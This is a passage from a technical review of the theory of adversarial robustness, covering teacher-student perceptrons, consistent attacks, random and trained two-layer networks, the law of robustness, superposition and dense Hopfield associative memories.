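boundary error = 2 ∫ from 0 to k of Dt Ψ(−t/tan θ).

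Better alignment with the teacher lowers the generalisation error but, for a given k, raises the boundary error. An input near the border counts towards the boundary error only if the student classifies it correctly before the attack, and a better student classifies more such inputs correctly. At k = 0.2, a student with a generalisation error of 5% has a boundary error of 11.5%, while a perfect student has a boundary error of 15.9%.

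Tanner and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, but the perfect student still has the lower robust error, at 15.9% compared with 16.5%. For a given k, the attacker can reach a fixed share of inputs, and the rest of the robust error comes from mistakes further from the border. Better alignment reduces those mistakes, so it can raise the robust error only if it also raises k.

### When adversarial training helps

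If there is only one kind of feature, A/q equals v/ω for every student, and training cannot change k. Adversarial training can then help only by bringing the student closer to the teacher, which ordinary training also does when examples are plentiful. Tanner and colleagues proved that the robust errors from the two kinds of training here differ by at most order 1/α. As α grows, the robust error approaches a constant, which can be zero only if there is neither label noise nor an attack. The result also covers the setting of Javanmard and colleagues.

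With two kinds of feature, k depends on how the student divides its weights between them. Suppose half of the coordinates have variance 5 and half have variance 0.2. The teacher's weights are equally large on both halves, the labels contain no noise, and the attacker can change all coordinates equally (v = 1). The table shows students that copy the teacher's weights on the high-variance half and keep all, half or none of the weight on the low-variance half.

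| Weight on fragile features | Generalisation error | Robust error at ε = 0.2 | Robust error at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as teacher | 0% | 9.9% | 46.5% |
| Half | 3.1% | 8.6% | 38.1% |
| None | 6.3% | 10.5% | 34.6% |

The fragile features contribute only 4% of the variance of the teacher's score, but half of A. Ignoring them completely is the best of the three options against the strong attack, but does more harm than good against the weak one.

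In a model with these two variances, Tanner and colleagues compared a defence concentrated on the robust features, one concentrated on the fragile features and a uniform one. With many examples, more protection for the fragile features raised the generalisation error and lowered the boundary error, and the robust error could rise or fall. They found the uniform defence effective because its penalty already falls mainly on the fragile features.

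Some features can be defended without hurting the student's alignment with the teacher. The student has weights in directions orthogonal to the teacher's weight vector only because of chance patterns in the training set. An attacker exploited the same kind of weights in the Gaussian clusters of Schmidt and colleagues. If the attack concentrates on these directions, a large enough ε_t removes the weights, and in the calculations of Tanner and colleagues the boundary error fell to zero. If the attack concentrates on the teacher's own direction, a single value of ε_t is best, and finding it requires cross-validation.

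Tanner and colleagues also tested linear classifiers on images, using principal components as features. On two classes of CIFAR-10, an attack on all components raised the error from 22.3% to 26.5%. Attacking only the fragile components raised it by the same amount, while attacking only the robust ones barely raised it from 22.3%. On Fashion-MNIST, the error rose from 4.0% to 6.4% when all components were attacked, 6.0% when only the fragile ones were, and 4.3% when only the robust ones were. These results are only weak support for the theory, because the team chose the cutoff between robust and fragile components by hand so that the fragile ones would explain most of the boundary error.

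Adversarial training resembles a penalty on large weights, but an ordinary ridge penalty does not replace it. When Tanner and colleagues chose the best λ for each ε_t, the generalisation error at a given α still depended on ε_t. For small ε_t, they approximated the effect of the attack with two penalties, proportional to P and √P.

### Attacks that leave the true score unchanged

Any attack that fools a perfect copy of the teacher also changes the teacher's answer. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, excluded such attacks by allowing only consistent ones. For a linear teacher, a consistent perturbation must be perpendicular to the teacher's weight vector.

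The attacker can then use only the part of the student's weight vector that is perpendicular to the teacher's. This part has length ‖w‖ sin θ, so a consistent ℓ2 attack of size ε can flip the student's answer exactly when

ε‖w‖ sin θ ≥ |w·x|.

Without the restriction, the condition is ε‖w‖ ≥ |w·x|. A consistent attack of size ε is therefore as effective as an unrestricted attack of size ε sin θ.

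Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian, the labels contain no noise and the student's generalisation error is 5%, which corresponds to an angle of 0.157. An input's distance from the student's border is the absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable. An unrestricted attack with ε = 1 flips the answer if this distance is below 1, as it is for 68% of inputs. A consistent attack requires a distance below sin 0.157 = 0.156, and 12% of inputs are that close.

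About a third of these consistent flips turn a wrong answer into a right one. After the worst consistent attack on each input, the student is wrong on 13.5% of inputs. This consistent robust error is the sum of the 5% that the student already got wrong and a consistent boundary error of 8.5%.

For small angles, the share of inputs that a consistent attack can flip is about 2.5ε times the generalisation error. At ε = 1, if the student's generalisation error is 1%, a consistent attack can flip 2.5% of inputs and an unrestricted attack can flip 68%. In this model, most of a good student's robust error therefore comes from perturbations that also change the teacher's score. In line with this, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro found that the consistent robust error falls faster than the standard robust error as the training set grows.

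Consistent attacks still work if their size is a fixed fraction of the input's length. With 10,000 coordinates, a typical input has length 100, and a consistent perturbation of length 10 flips the answer of the student with 5% error on 88% of inputs. As the dimension grows, this share approaches 100% unless the student matches the teacher exactly. A student with continuous weights never matches it exactly at finite α, since even the Bayes-optimal error falls only as 1/α. With binary weights, enough examples determine the teacher exactly, and no consistent attack can flip the answer of a student that finds it.

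The definition of a consistent attack excludes some perturbations that preserve the label, such as one that changes the teacher's score from 3 to 2. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro therefore describe the consistent robust error as a lower bound on vulnerability to label-preserving attacks, and the standard robust error as an upper bound.

### More features than necessary

Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro also asked whether overparameterisation makes a classifier more vulnerable. In their second model, d hidden variables determine the label, and the student sees p features, which are noisy linear measurements of these variables. When p exceeds d, some features can be pure noise. The attacker changes the hidden variables, which in turn changes the features.

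Extra features can protect the student because weights on pure-noise features add to its score, and the attacker cannot exploit those weights. An attacker who could change the features directly could exploit them.

With the best ridge penalty and training attack, the effect of extra features depended on the error measure. As p grew over the plotted range of p/n, the consistent robust error fell, while the standard robust error and the consistent boundary error stayed almost constant or rose slightly. The consistent robust error is the generalisation error plus the consistent boundary error, so its fall must have come from fewer mistakes on unaltered inputs. The best number of features also depended on the amount of data.

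The trends reverse when p/n becomes extremely large. The student's alignment with the teacher then vanishes and its generalisation error approaches 50%. The consistent robust error rises, while the consistent boundary error falls because the student makes fewer correct predictions for an attack to overturn. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro suggest that this reversal may help explain why experiments on large networks have given conflicting results about overparameterisation. They saw the same qualitative trends when they trained a two-layer ReLU network on the same kind of data, although their theory does not cover feature learning.

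### Matching the penalty to the attack

The dual norm in the training loss suggests which penalty to use. For example, a vector with 10,000 weights of size 0.01 and a vector with 100 weights of size 0.1 and the rest zero both have an ℓ2 norm of 1, so an ℓ2 attack lowers both margins equally. But their ℓ1 norms are 100 and 10, so an ℓ∞ attack lowers the first margin ten times as much. A defender against ℓ∞ attacks might therefore penalise the ℓ1 norm.

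In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) tested this idea by extending the exact equations to other attacks and penalties. They used Gaussian inputs and tuned the strength of each penalty. Against ℓ∞ attacks, the ℓ1 penalty gave a lower robust error than the ℓ2 penalty when examples were scarce and the attack was strong. Simulations with 1,000 coordinates agreed with the theory.

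The advantage came from the boundary error, which went to zero for the ℓ1 penalty as α approached zero, but not for the ℓ2 or ℓ3 penalty. With so few examples, the generalisation error is close to 50% for any penalty, so the ℓ1 penalty only keeps the attack from making the student worse than guessing.

At α = 1, the best exponent r in the penalty Σ|w_i|^r fell smoothly from 2 for weak attacks to 1 for strong ones. For attacks that can move some features further than others, a penalty based on the dual norm again gave the lowest robust error, and its advantage grew with the size of the attack.

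Worst-case theory supports the same choice. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues used Rademacher complexity to bound the gap between robust training error and robust error on new inputs. One part of their bound is proportional to ε/√n times the largest dual norm the penalty allows. The bound is too loose to predict the error, but it holds for any distribution of inputs and explains why the choice of penalty matters more as ε grows.

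### How training proceeds

The results so far describe the weights that minimise the training loss. In *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, Sabelli (2026) derived how the weights change during stochastic gradient descent when every step uses a new example. Saad and Solla had done this for ordinary training with a handful of overlaps. Sabelli allows the inputs to have a different variance in every direction, so the equations must track each direction separately. The equations cover regression and the classification of two Gaussian clusters, both under ℓ2 attacks.

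Linear regression gives the simplest result. Let s be the root mean squared error without an attack. An attack of size ε increases the absolute error on every example by ε‖w‖. For a Gaussian error, the average absolute value is √(2/π) s, so half the mean squared error under attack is

½s² + √(2/π) ε s‖w‖ + ½ε²‖w‖².

The gradient of this expression is the gradient of ridge regression, with a learning rate and a penalty that change during training. With r = ‖w‖/s, adversarial training multiplies the learning rate by 1 + √(2/π) εr and adds the penalty

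λ_eff = (ε² + √(2/π) ε/r) / (1 + √(2/π) εr).

At ε = 0.1, the penalty is 0.80 for r = 0.1, 0.083 for r = 1 and 0.010 for r = 10. The learning-rate multiplier rises from 1.01 to 1.80 over the same range. Adversarial training therefore penalises the weights strongly while the error is large relative to them, and much less once the fit is good.

If r settles at a constant value, the weights approach a ridge solution. In a direction where the inputs have variance ω, the student's weight is a fraction ω/(ω + λ_eff) of the teacher's. At λ_eff = 0.1, the fraction is 91% for ω = 1 and 9% for ω = 0.01. As in the classification model, adversarial training mainly suppresses fragile directions.

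Under attack, no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the best weights. In noise-free least squares without an attack, the teacher's weights fit every example exactly, so the steps shrink to zero as the student approaches them. A constant learning rate below a known threshold then brings the student steadily closer. Under attack, even the best weights leave an error on each example, and the individual steps do not shrink to zero. Sabelli showed that the largest learning rate that still brings the weights closer to the optimum falls to zero as they approach it.

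Sabelli also calculated two ideal schedules, one that reduces the distance to the optimum as fast as possible and one that reduces the loss under attack as fast as possible. The second can be slower overall when the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. Neither can be used directly, because both depend on quantities that a practitioner does not know, such as the optimal weights.

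## Two-layer networks under attack

A perceptron is vulnerable because many small changes to its input add up in the weighted sum. In a network with hidden units, the architecture, the training method and the data may each contribute to vulnerability. Untrained networks help separate these causes because their sensitivity cannot come from training or data.

### Networks with random weights

Consider a network with one hidden layer of k units,

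f(x) = (1/√k) Σ a_i g(w_i·x),

where g is the activation function. Each output weight a_i is +1 or −1 at random, and the coordinates of each w_i are Gaussian with variance 1/d. The input x has length √d, so its coordinates have typical size 1. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that one gradient step with a length of order 1 flips the sign of the output. For a smooth activation, the argument rests on the sizes of three quantities:

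- **The output is of order 1.** Each w_i·x is a standard Gaussian number. A sum of k such terms with random signs grows as √k, which the factor 1/√k cancels.
- **The gradient has length of order 1.** It equals (1/√k) Σ a_i g′(w_i·x) w_i, which is also a sum with random signs, now of vectors whose length is about 1.
- **The curvature is at most of order 1/√d, up to logarithms.** Along a fixed direction u of length 1, the second derivative is (1/√k) Σ a_i g″(w_i·x)(w_i·u)². Each (w_i·u)² is about 1/d, so the sum is too. In the worst of all directions, it is larger by a factor of about √d.

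A step of length s therefore changes the gradient by at most about s/√d, so the network is almost linear around x until s becomes comparable to √d, the length of the input. Following the gradient for a distance |f|/‖∇f‖, which is of order 1, brings the output to zero, and a slightly longer step flips its sign.

For ReLU units, the variance of the output and the squared length of the gradient are both ½, so the length of the smallest step that flips the output is roughly the absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable. With 10,000 input coordinates, the input has length 100, and a step of length 2 is enough to flip the output about 95% of the time. The result is the same for a perceptron, so random hidden units leave the function as fragile as a linear one.

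ReLU has no second derivative at its kink, so Bubeck and colleagues bounded the number of hidden units that switch on or off during the step. In the example, a step of length 2 in a random direction switches fewer than 1% of them. They also note that for ReLU, a step along Σ a_i w_i works for every input, although it must be about √2 times as long. In simulations with one hidden layer, a step along the gradient flipped the output in every trial once d and k both exceeded 50.

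If the network is infinitely wide and g is a Hermite polynomial of degree p, then f is the energy function of the spherical p-spin model, a standard model of a spin glass. Mathematicians had already described this model's energy landscape in the same terms.

Daniely and Schacham (2020) gave the first proof for ℓ2 attacks in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, but it required every layer to be much narrower than the one before. Bubeck and colleagues allowed wide hidden layers, but not exponentially wide ones. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to any fixed number of layers, provided that no layer is extremely narrow compared with the widest. They also showed that the vulnerability disappears in very deep random networks, because their output is almost constant and an attack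 cannot flip its sign.

*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the limit on width, proving that exponentially wide networks are no safer. The proof fixes the values w_i·x, which determine the derivatives g′(w_i·x). The parts of the weight vectors perpendicular to x remain independent Gaussian vectors, so the gradient is a small multiple of x plus a Gaussian vector of known length, whatever the width.

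These theorems concern sensitivity rather than error, because no correct answer is defined for a random network. Training could also remove the near-linearity. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to tell odd from even MNIST digits, with images scaled to length 28. For most of 1,000 test images, gradient descent found an adversarial perturbation a few units long, as the theory of random networks would suggest. But Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks are vulnerable for the same reason as random ones.

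### Exact results after training

*On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (Dohmatob and Bietti, 2022) compares several kinds of training on one task. The inputs are standard Gaussian, the target is the quadratic function xᵀBx minus its mean, and the learner has unlimited noise-free data. Sensitivity is the average squared length of the network's gradient, divided by the same quantity for the target. Test error is the mean squared error divided by that of a model that always predicts zero.

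A fully trained network with k quadratic hidden units learns the k strongest directions of B. If these contain a share S of the sum of squared eigenvalues, then

test error = 1 − S and sensitivity = S.

Test error and sensitivity also sum to 1 in very wide random-features models, where the sensitivity S measures how well the random weights match the target. The same is true of the neural tangent model of lazy training when the target depends equally on all directions. In that case, S = k/d when the number of hidden units k is smaller than the number of inputs d, so a network with half as many hidden units as inputs has a test error and a sensitivity of 0.5 each.

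What Dohmatob and Bietti call a trade-off has a simple geometric explanation. In each case the trained network is the part of the target that the model can represent, which is uncorrelated with the part left out. By Pythagoras' theorem, the mean squares of the two parts add up to the target's. For these quadratic functions, sensitivity is proportional to the mean square. A network that omits half of the target is therefore less sensitive than the target, for the same reason that a constant function is, and a perfect network is exactly as sensitive.

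They also report that large random initial weights make a lazily trained network more sensitive without changing its test error. This is hard to reconcile with the model. With quadratic units, the trainable part can cancel the initial function, so training to the minimum should give the same network for any initial output weights. If some of the initial function remained, it would also raise the test error.

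The number of parameters matters differently when data are limited. In *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, Hassani and Javanmard (2022) calculated the exact robust squared error of a random-features model after adversarial training. They worked in the proportional limit, with an ℓ2 attack of size ε on the inputs. As in the example from Mei and Montanari's model, the target is β·x plus noise, with β of length 1, and the N features are ReLU units.

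Hassani and Javanmard's calculation uses the near-linearity of random networks. A bounded attack switches very few ReLU features on or off, so the worst attack increases the absolute error on an example by ε times the length of the model's gradient there. This length is almost the same for nearly all training inputs. They then replaced the features with Gaussian variables that have the same correlations, and used an inequality for Gaussian processes to reduce training to an optimisation over five numbers. Simulations with d = 100 and n = 300 agreed closely with the formula.

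Without an attack, the error follows Mei and Montanari's double descent curve, which is lowest at infinite N. But with three examples per dimension and no label noise, the robust error for attacks up to ε = 0.5 is lowest at some finite N above n and rises beyond that. With 100 examples per dimension and ε = 0.1, the robust error in one setting rises with N over the whole plotted range. The peak also moves from N = n towards larger N as the attack gets stronger.

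For ε of 1 or more, the adversarially trained model does worse than always predicting zero, whatever the number of features. This is weak evidence against large models, because an attack of size 1 can change β·x by as much as its typical size. Even an exact copy of the target then has a robust squared error of 1 without noise, the same as the zero prediction. With noise of variance 0.5, the copy's error is 2.63, compared with 1.5 for the zero prediction. The results for weak attacks are therefore more informative.

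Hassani and Javanmard also trained without a ridge penalty. A strong enough penalty would make any of their models predict zero, so a model with a well-chosen penalty can never do worse than predicting zero. With a tuned penalty, extra features can even help by some measures, as in the classification model of Vilucchio and colleagues.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021) gave a reason to want more parameters. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, they proved that fitting noisy data with a smooth function requires far more parameters than just fitting the data. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio of output change to input change. If L is small, no small perturbation can change the output much.

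The theorem concerns n independent examples with labels between −1 and 1 and a class of models with p parameters. It makes three assumptions:

- The labels contain noise. Given the input, the label still has an average variance σ² above zero.
- The parameters are not extremely large, and a small change in them changes the model's output only slightly.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or are a mixture of a few groups that do. As Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) define it in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, this means that any bounded function with Lipschitz constant L differs from its average by t or more with probability at most 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), for a fixed constant c.

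Points drawn uniformly from a sphere of radius 1 satisfy isoperimetry, a form of the concentration of measure that Gilmer and colleagues used for their two spheres.

Suppose a model's mean squared error on the training set is at most σ² − h, so that it has fitted part of the noise. Then, with high probability, every such model in the class satisfies

L ≥ constant × h √(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. To keep L of order 1, the model needs about nd parameters, whereas about n are usually enough to fit the labels.

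The proof combines the chance that one fixed function fits the noise with a count of the functions available. Let z_i be the noise in label i. To fit noise, a function f must have a clearly positive average of f(x_i) z_i over the training set. By isoperimetry, f(x_i) typically differs from its mean by only about L/√d. The noise gives these small differences random signs, so their average over n examples is about L/√(nd). Bubeck and Sellke showed that the probability of this average reaching h/8 is at most

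2 exp(−h²nd/(10⁴cL²)).

The constant part of f contributes little, because the noise averages to nearly zero. A class with p bounded parameters contains roughly e^p clearly different functions, up to a logarithm in the exponent. So some function in the class can fit the noise only if p is at least of order h²nd/L², and solving for L gives the law. The binary perceptron's thresholds came from a similar comparison between the number of candidates and the chance that each one fits.

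If a model exactly fits random labels on 60,000 training inputs with 784 coordinates, the size of MNIST, then σ² = h = 1 and nd is about 47 million. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a model with 60,000 parameters must have a Lipschitz constant of at least 28, and a constant near 1 requires about 47 million parameters. For real images, the relevant dimension is smaller than the number of pixels.

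*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) gives an explicit version of the law of robustness, with a constant of 1/512. Two perpendicular inputs of length 1 are √2 apart, so any function that fits opposite labels on them has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1.41. With c = 1 and logarithms ignored, the explicit bound exceeds this trivial value only for models with fewer than about 90 parameters. The law therefore describes how the required size grows with n and d, but does not give a usable minimum for a particular dataset.

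### Unbounded weights and other limits of the law

Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with huge weights that violate the law, so a bound on the size of the weights is necessary in general. Bubeck, Yuanzhi Li and Dheeraj Nagaraj conjectured in 2020 that the law holds for two-layer networks without such a bound. A two-layer network with k hidden units has about kd parameters, so the law becomes L ≥ constant × √(n/k), and a smooth fit to random labels takes about one hidden unit per example. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved the conjecture up to a logarithmic factor for ReLU and other piecewise-linear activations.

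Unbounded weights have too many settings to count, so Shmalo counted functions instead. Each hidden unit in a ReLU network gives the output a kink, an abrupt change in slope along a flat surface. Kinks on different surfaces cannot cancel except where the surfaces cross. A function with Lipschitz constant L can change its slope by at most 2L, which limits the size of every kink however large the weights are. Large weights that cancel each other therefore add nothing to the count. The argument does not work for smooth activations, which have no kinks. Shmalo also constructed a ReLU network with 2n hidden units that fits well-separated, high-dimensional data with a Lipschitz constant of order 1, so the dependence on width is right when k is close to n.

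The law gives only a necessary condition for a smooth fit. A network with nd parameters may still be very sensitive, because training has to find the smooth solution among the many that fit. A classifier with a large Lipschitz constant may still be robust on typical inputs, since its steepest slope may occur far from them. The law applies only to models that fit noise, so it does not conflict with the results of Hassani and Javanmard, who argue that a model may be more robust if it leaves some training error.

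### Gradient descent and averaged features

Gradient descent can produce a fragile network even when a robust one exists and the data are easy to classify. Montanari and Wu cite a 2022 proof by Gal Vardi, Gilad Yehudai and Ohad Shamir that trained two-layer ReLU networks are non-robust if they fit the training data perfectly and the number of examples is at most about √d. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023), Spencer Frei, Vardi and colleagues proved a similar result for data that form clusters with nearly perpendicular centres. Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, leads to networks that classify new examples well but are highly vulnerable to small ℓ2 attacks.

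The mechanism appears in a simplified version with C clusters, whose centres μ_j are perpendicular and have length √d. Half of the clusters have label +1 and half have label −1. A network with only two ReLU units can classify all of them. The first unit's weight vector is the sum of the positive centres divided by d, and the second's is the sum of the negative centres divided by d. The network outputs the first unit's response minus the second's, which is +1 at every positive centre and −1 at every negative one.

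An attacker can perturb a positive centre by subtracting a fraction 1/C of every positive centre and adding the same fraction of every negative one. This lowers the first unit's response from 1 to ½ and raises the second's from 0 to ½, so the output is zero. The perturbation has length √(d/C). With d = 10,000 and C = 100, the input has length 100 and the perturbation has length only 10. The same perturbation brings the output to zero at every positive centre.

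A more robust network has one unit per cluster, which responds only if μ_j·x/d exceeds ½. No perturbation shorter than √d/2, or 50 in the example, can switch off the right unit or switch on a wrong one. Gradient descent is less likely to find this network because it tends to favour solutions with small weights. One measure of weight size is the sum over units of the output weight times the length of the weight vector. By this measure, ignoring thresholds, the robust network needs weights √(2C) times as large for the same output at the centres, a factor of 14 for 100 clusters.

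*Feature Averaging* (2024), by Binghui Li, Zhixuan Pan and colleagues, proved that gradient descent does learn such averages of cluster centres in a two-layer ReLU network. It also found that if the training labels identify the individual cluster, the network learns separate features, and a binary classifier built from them is much more robust. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024), Hancheng Min and René Vidal instead replaced the ReLU with a version that raises each unit's response to a power. Many weak responses then add up to much less than one strong response, which blocks the attack.

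The fragile solution therefore results from the training method, the activation and the labels together, because changing the activation or the labels avoids it. The theory relies on nearly perpendicular clusters. In the simplified version, the attack's length is 1/√C of the input's, so averaging makes a network very fragile only if it combines many features. For a random network, the fraction is about 1/√d, which is ten times smaller in the example.

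### Superposition

Another account locates the problem in how a network stores its features. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has hidden units, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular and each feature slightly activates the others. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Their model compresses n features into m hidden units, with m smaller than n, and then reconstructs them:

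output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Column i of the matrix W is the direction representing feature i. If most features are zero on any given input, interference is rare, and a negative bias b can suppress much of it. The model then gains more from storing extra features than it loses through interference.

An attacker can activate many features slightly at the same time. Suppose 1,000 features share 100 hidden units and their directions are random unit vectors. Two directions then overlap by about ±0.1. Before the ReLU, each output has weight 1 on its own feature and about ±0.1 on each of the other 999, so its weight vector has length √(1 + 999/100), or about 3.3. Without superposition, this length is 1. If the attacker changes every feature by 0.01, each in the harmful direction, the reconstructed feature shifts by about 1.

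Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, and that it closely followed the number of features per hidden unit. They were cautious about extending these results to practical networks, for which other explanations of adversarial examples exist.

Two papers from 2025 tested the idea further. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis changed the amount of superposition in toy models and found that robustness changed with it. Adversarial training also reduced superposition in both the toy models and the image network ResNet-18. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Edward Stevinson and colleagues controlled superposition in synthetic tasks and showed that it is enough to make a network vulnerable. The arrangement of the features also predicted which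 perturbations an attack would use. They reported similar patterns in a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10.

The toy-model experiments are good evidence that superposition can cause vulnerability, because they change superposition directly. The ResNet-18 result is weaker evidence, because that experiment changes robustness rather than superposition, and adversarial training also alters many other properties of a network. Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real network, so estimates of its superposition are indirect. Superposition is also not necessary for vulnerability, since perceptrons are vulnerable without having any hidden features to store.

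## Associative memories and their robustness

A Hopfield network is an associative memory, which restores a stored pattern from a damaged copy. It encodes whole patterns in one shared set of couplings, where they interfere with each other much as features do in superposition. It is the closest of the solvable models to a literal spin glass.

The network has N neurons, each in a state s_i of +1 or −1, and stores M patterns ξ^μ, each a list of N such values. The Hebb rule sets the coupling between neurons i and j to

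J_ij = (1/N) Σ ξ_i^μ ξ_j^μ, with μ running from 1 to M,

so neurons that agree in most patterns get a positive coupling. The energy has the same form as in a spin glass:

E = −½ Σ J_ij s_i s_j.

During retrieval, the neurons update one at a time, and each takes the sign of its field h_i = Σ J_ij s_j. A neuron flips only if s_i and h_i have opposite signs, so each flip changes the energy by a negative amount, 2s_i h_i. The energy therefore falls until the network reaches a local minimum. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (Dehghani, 2026) simulates 400 neurons with 18 random patterns. Starting from one pattern with 28% of its values flipped, the network recovered the original pattern completely.

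Some local minima are not stored patterns. Up to a constant, the energy equals −(N/2) Σ m_μ², where m_μ = (1/N) Σ ξ_i^μ s_i is the overlap with pattern μ, so a state that resembles several patterns at once can also have low energy. For example, a majority vote among three random patterns has overlap ½ with each and can be a local minimum.

### The breakdown at 0.138 patterns per neuron

When the network is in one of its stored patterns, each neuron's field has a signal of size 1 that favours the right value. The other patterns add noise with variance α = M/N. At α = 0.138, this noise alone would make 0.36% of the neurons wrong. But wrong neurons change the overlaps with the other patterns, which increases the noise and makes more neurons wrong.

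Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, used the replica method to calculate where this feedback ends. At zero temperature, the overlap m with the retrieved pattern satisfies

m = erf(m/√(2αr)), where r = 1/(1−C)² and C = √(2/(παr)) e^(−m²/(2αr)).

Here erf is the error function, r is the factor by which the feedback multiplies the noise variance, and C measures how strongly the neurons respond to a small change in their fields. At α = 0.138, r is about 1.5 and about 1.5% of the neurons are wrong. For larger α the only solution is m = 0, so retrieval changes abruptly from almost perfect to failed. Replica symmetry breaking raises the threshold only from 0.1379 to 0.1382.

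The result resolved an apparent contradiction. Hopfield had estimated from simulations that a network can store 0.1 to 0.2 patterns per neuron, while others had proved that the patterns themselves are stable only if their number, M, is below N/(2 log N). For 10,000 neurons, that limit is 543 patterns, but it rises to 1,380 if a small share of the neurons in a recalled pattern may be wrong.

The Hebb rule is far from the best way to choose the couplings. Each neuron is a perceptron that computes its state from the states of the others, so by Gardner's result some couplings make nearly 2N random patterns stable, if the couplings need not be symmetric.

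At a positive temperature the updates are partly random, and the network has three phases. The overlap q between two independent samples of the network's state distinguishes them, together with m:

- In the **paramagnetic** phase, m and q are both zero and the neurons fluctuate freely.
- In the **spin-glass** phase, q is positive but m is zero. The neurons freeze into states that resemble no single pattern.
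- In the **retrieval** phase, m and q are both positive.

The spin-glass phase begins when the temperature falls below 1 + √α. Retrieval states appear at lower temperatures if α is below 0.138, but spin-glass states have lower energy unless α is below 0.051. Memory still works between these two values of α, because energy barriers proportional to N keep a network that starts close to a pattern from leaving it.

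### Interactions among more than two neurons

A dense associative memory can store far more patterns than it has neurons. Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, used the energy

E = −Σ_μ F(Σ_i ξ_i^μ s_i), with F(x) = x^p.

For p = 2 this is the Hopfield network. For larger p, multiplying out the power gives products of p neurons, which physicists call p-body interactions.

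The capacity grows as N^(p−1). Flipping one neuron of a stored pattern raises that pattern's own energy term by about 2pN^(p−1). For any other random pattern, the sum inside F is only about √N, so the flip changes that pattern's term by roughly 2pN^((p−1)/2), with a random sign. Because the signs are random, the changes in M such terms add up to only about √M times this amount, which stays below the increase in the stored pattern's own term until M is of order N^(p−1).

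Krotov and Hopfield estimate that a network of 1,000 neurons can store 72 patterns at p = 2, about 24,000 at p = 3 and 4.8 million at p = 4 if every neuron has to be right. The increase comes from having more couplings. Going from p = 2 to p = 3 raises the number of distinct couplings from 500,000 to about 170 million, but the network still stores roughly one bit for every seven couplings.

Gaikwad (2026), in *Algorithmic Analysis of Dense Associative Memory*, measured the capacity for p = 3 in simulations. It rose from 450 patterns with 100 neurons to 16,915 with 500, slightly faster than the square of the number of neurons. These patterns were random, and patterns that resemble one another are much harder to store. A network of 1,024 neurons storing black-and-white versions of CIFAR-10 photographs almost always restored an image when it stored ten, but did so in at most 17% of trials when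 it stored 200.

### From features to prototypes

Increasing the power p also shifts the network from using many memories for each answer to relying on the closest one. If an input has overlap 0.6 with one memory and 0.5 with another, the first contributes 1.4 times as much to the energy as the second at p = 2 and about 240 times as much at p = 30.

Krotov and Hopfield trained such networks to classify MNIST digits. The 784 pixels and ten class labels are neurons. The pixels stay fixed, and a single update of the label neurons gives the classification. Gradient descent sets the 2,000 memories, which need not be copies of training images. The network is equivalent to one with a single hidden layer, and p = 2 corresponds to ReLU units. At p = 2 and 3, the memories were features, which are fragments useful for recognising several digits. At p = 20 and 30, most were prototypes, each resembling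 a whole digit.

*Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs* (Krotov and Hopfield, 2017) tests how this change affects adversarial perturbations. It compares networks with p = 2, 3, 20 and 30, whose ordinary test errors are all between 1.4% and 1.8%. Starting from a test image, it follows the gradient towards the digit the network ranks second until the two classes are tied. At p = 2 and 3, the resulting image looks like the original with some speckled noise. At p = 30, it looks like a blend of two digits, which a person might also find ambiguous.

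They then took the perturbed images one step past the tie and showed them to the other networks. Images that fooled the network with p = 2 also tended to fool the one with p = 3, and vice versa, but the network with p = 30 still classified 97% of these images correctly. Images made with p = 30 did fool the networks with small p.

This is good evidence that prototype networks have different weaknesses from ReLU networks, but weaker evidence that they are robust. Krotov and Hopfield judged the images by eye and did not measure the robust error for perturbations of a fixed size. The 97% figure also comes from attacks designed for other networks. The high power is not sufficient by itself, because ordinary deep networks with such activations did better than ReLU networks but worse than the dense memories.

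### Learning a pattern from examples

Thériault and Tantari (2024), in *Dense Hopfield networks in the teacher-student setting*, solved a model that shows both regimes and derived a formula for the largest tolerable attack. The teacher is a dense memory with a single pattern ξ*. It generates M examples by sampling the states of its neurons at some temperature, and the student infers ξ* from them. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of the student's guess ξ is set by the energy of a dense memory that stores the examples as its patterns, so learning is equivalent to retrieval from that memory.

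At a low teacher temperature, every example resembles ξ*, so the student can learn by aligning with any of them, as in the prototype regime. At a high temperature, a single example has almost no overlap with ξ*, so the student has to combine weak evidence from many examples, as in the feature regime. In this high-temperature case, if the teacher and student have the same p and temperature, learning becomes possible at exactly the value of α where a network storing random patterns enters its spin-glass phase.

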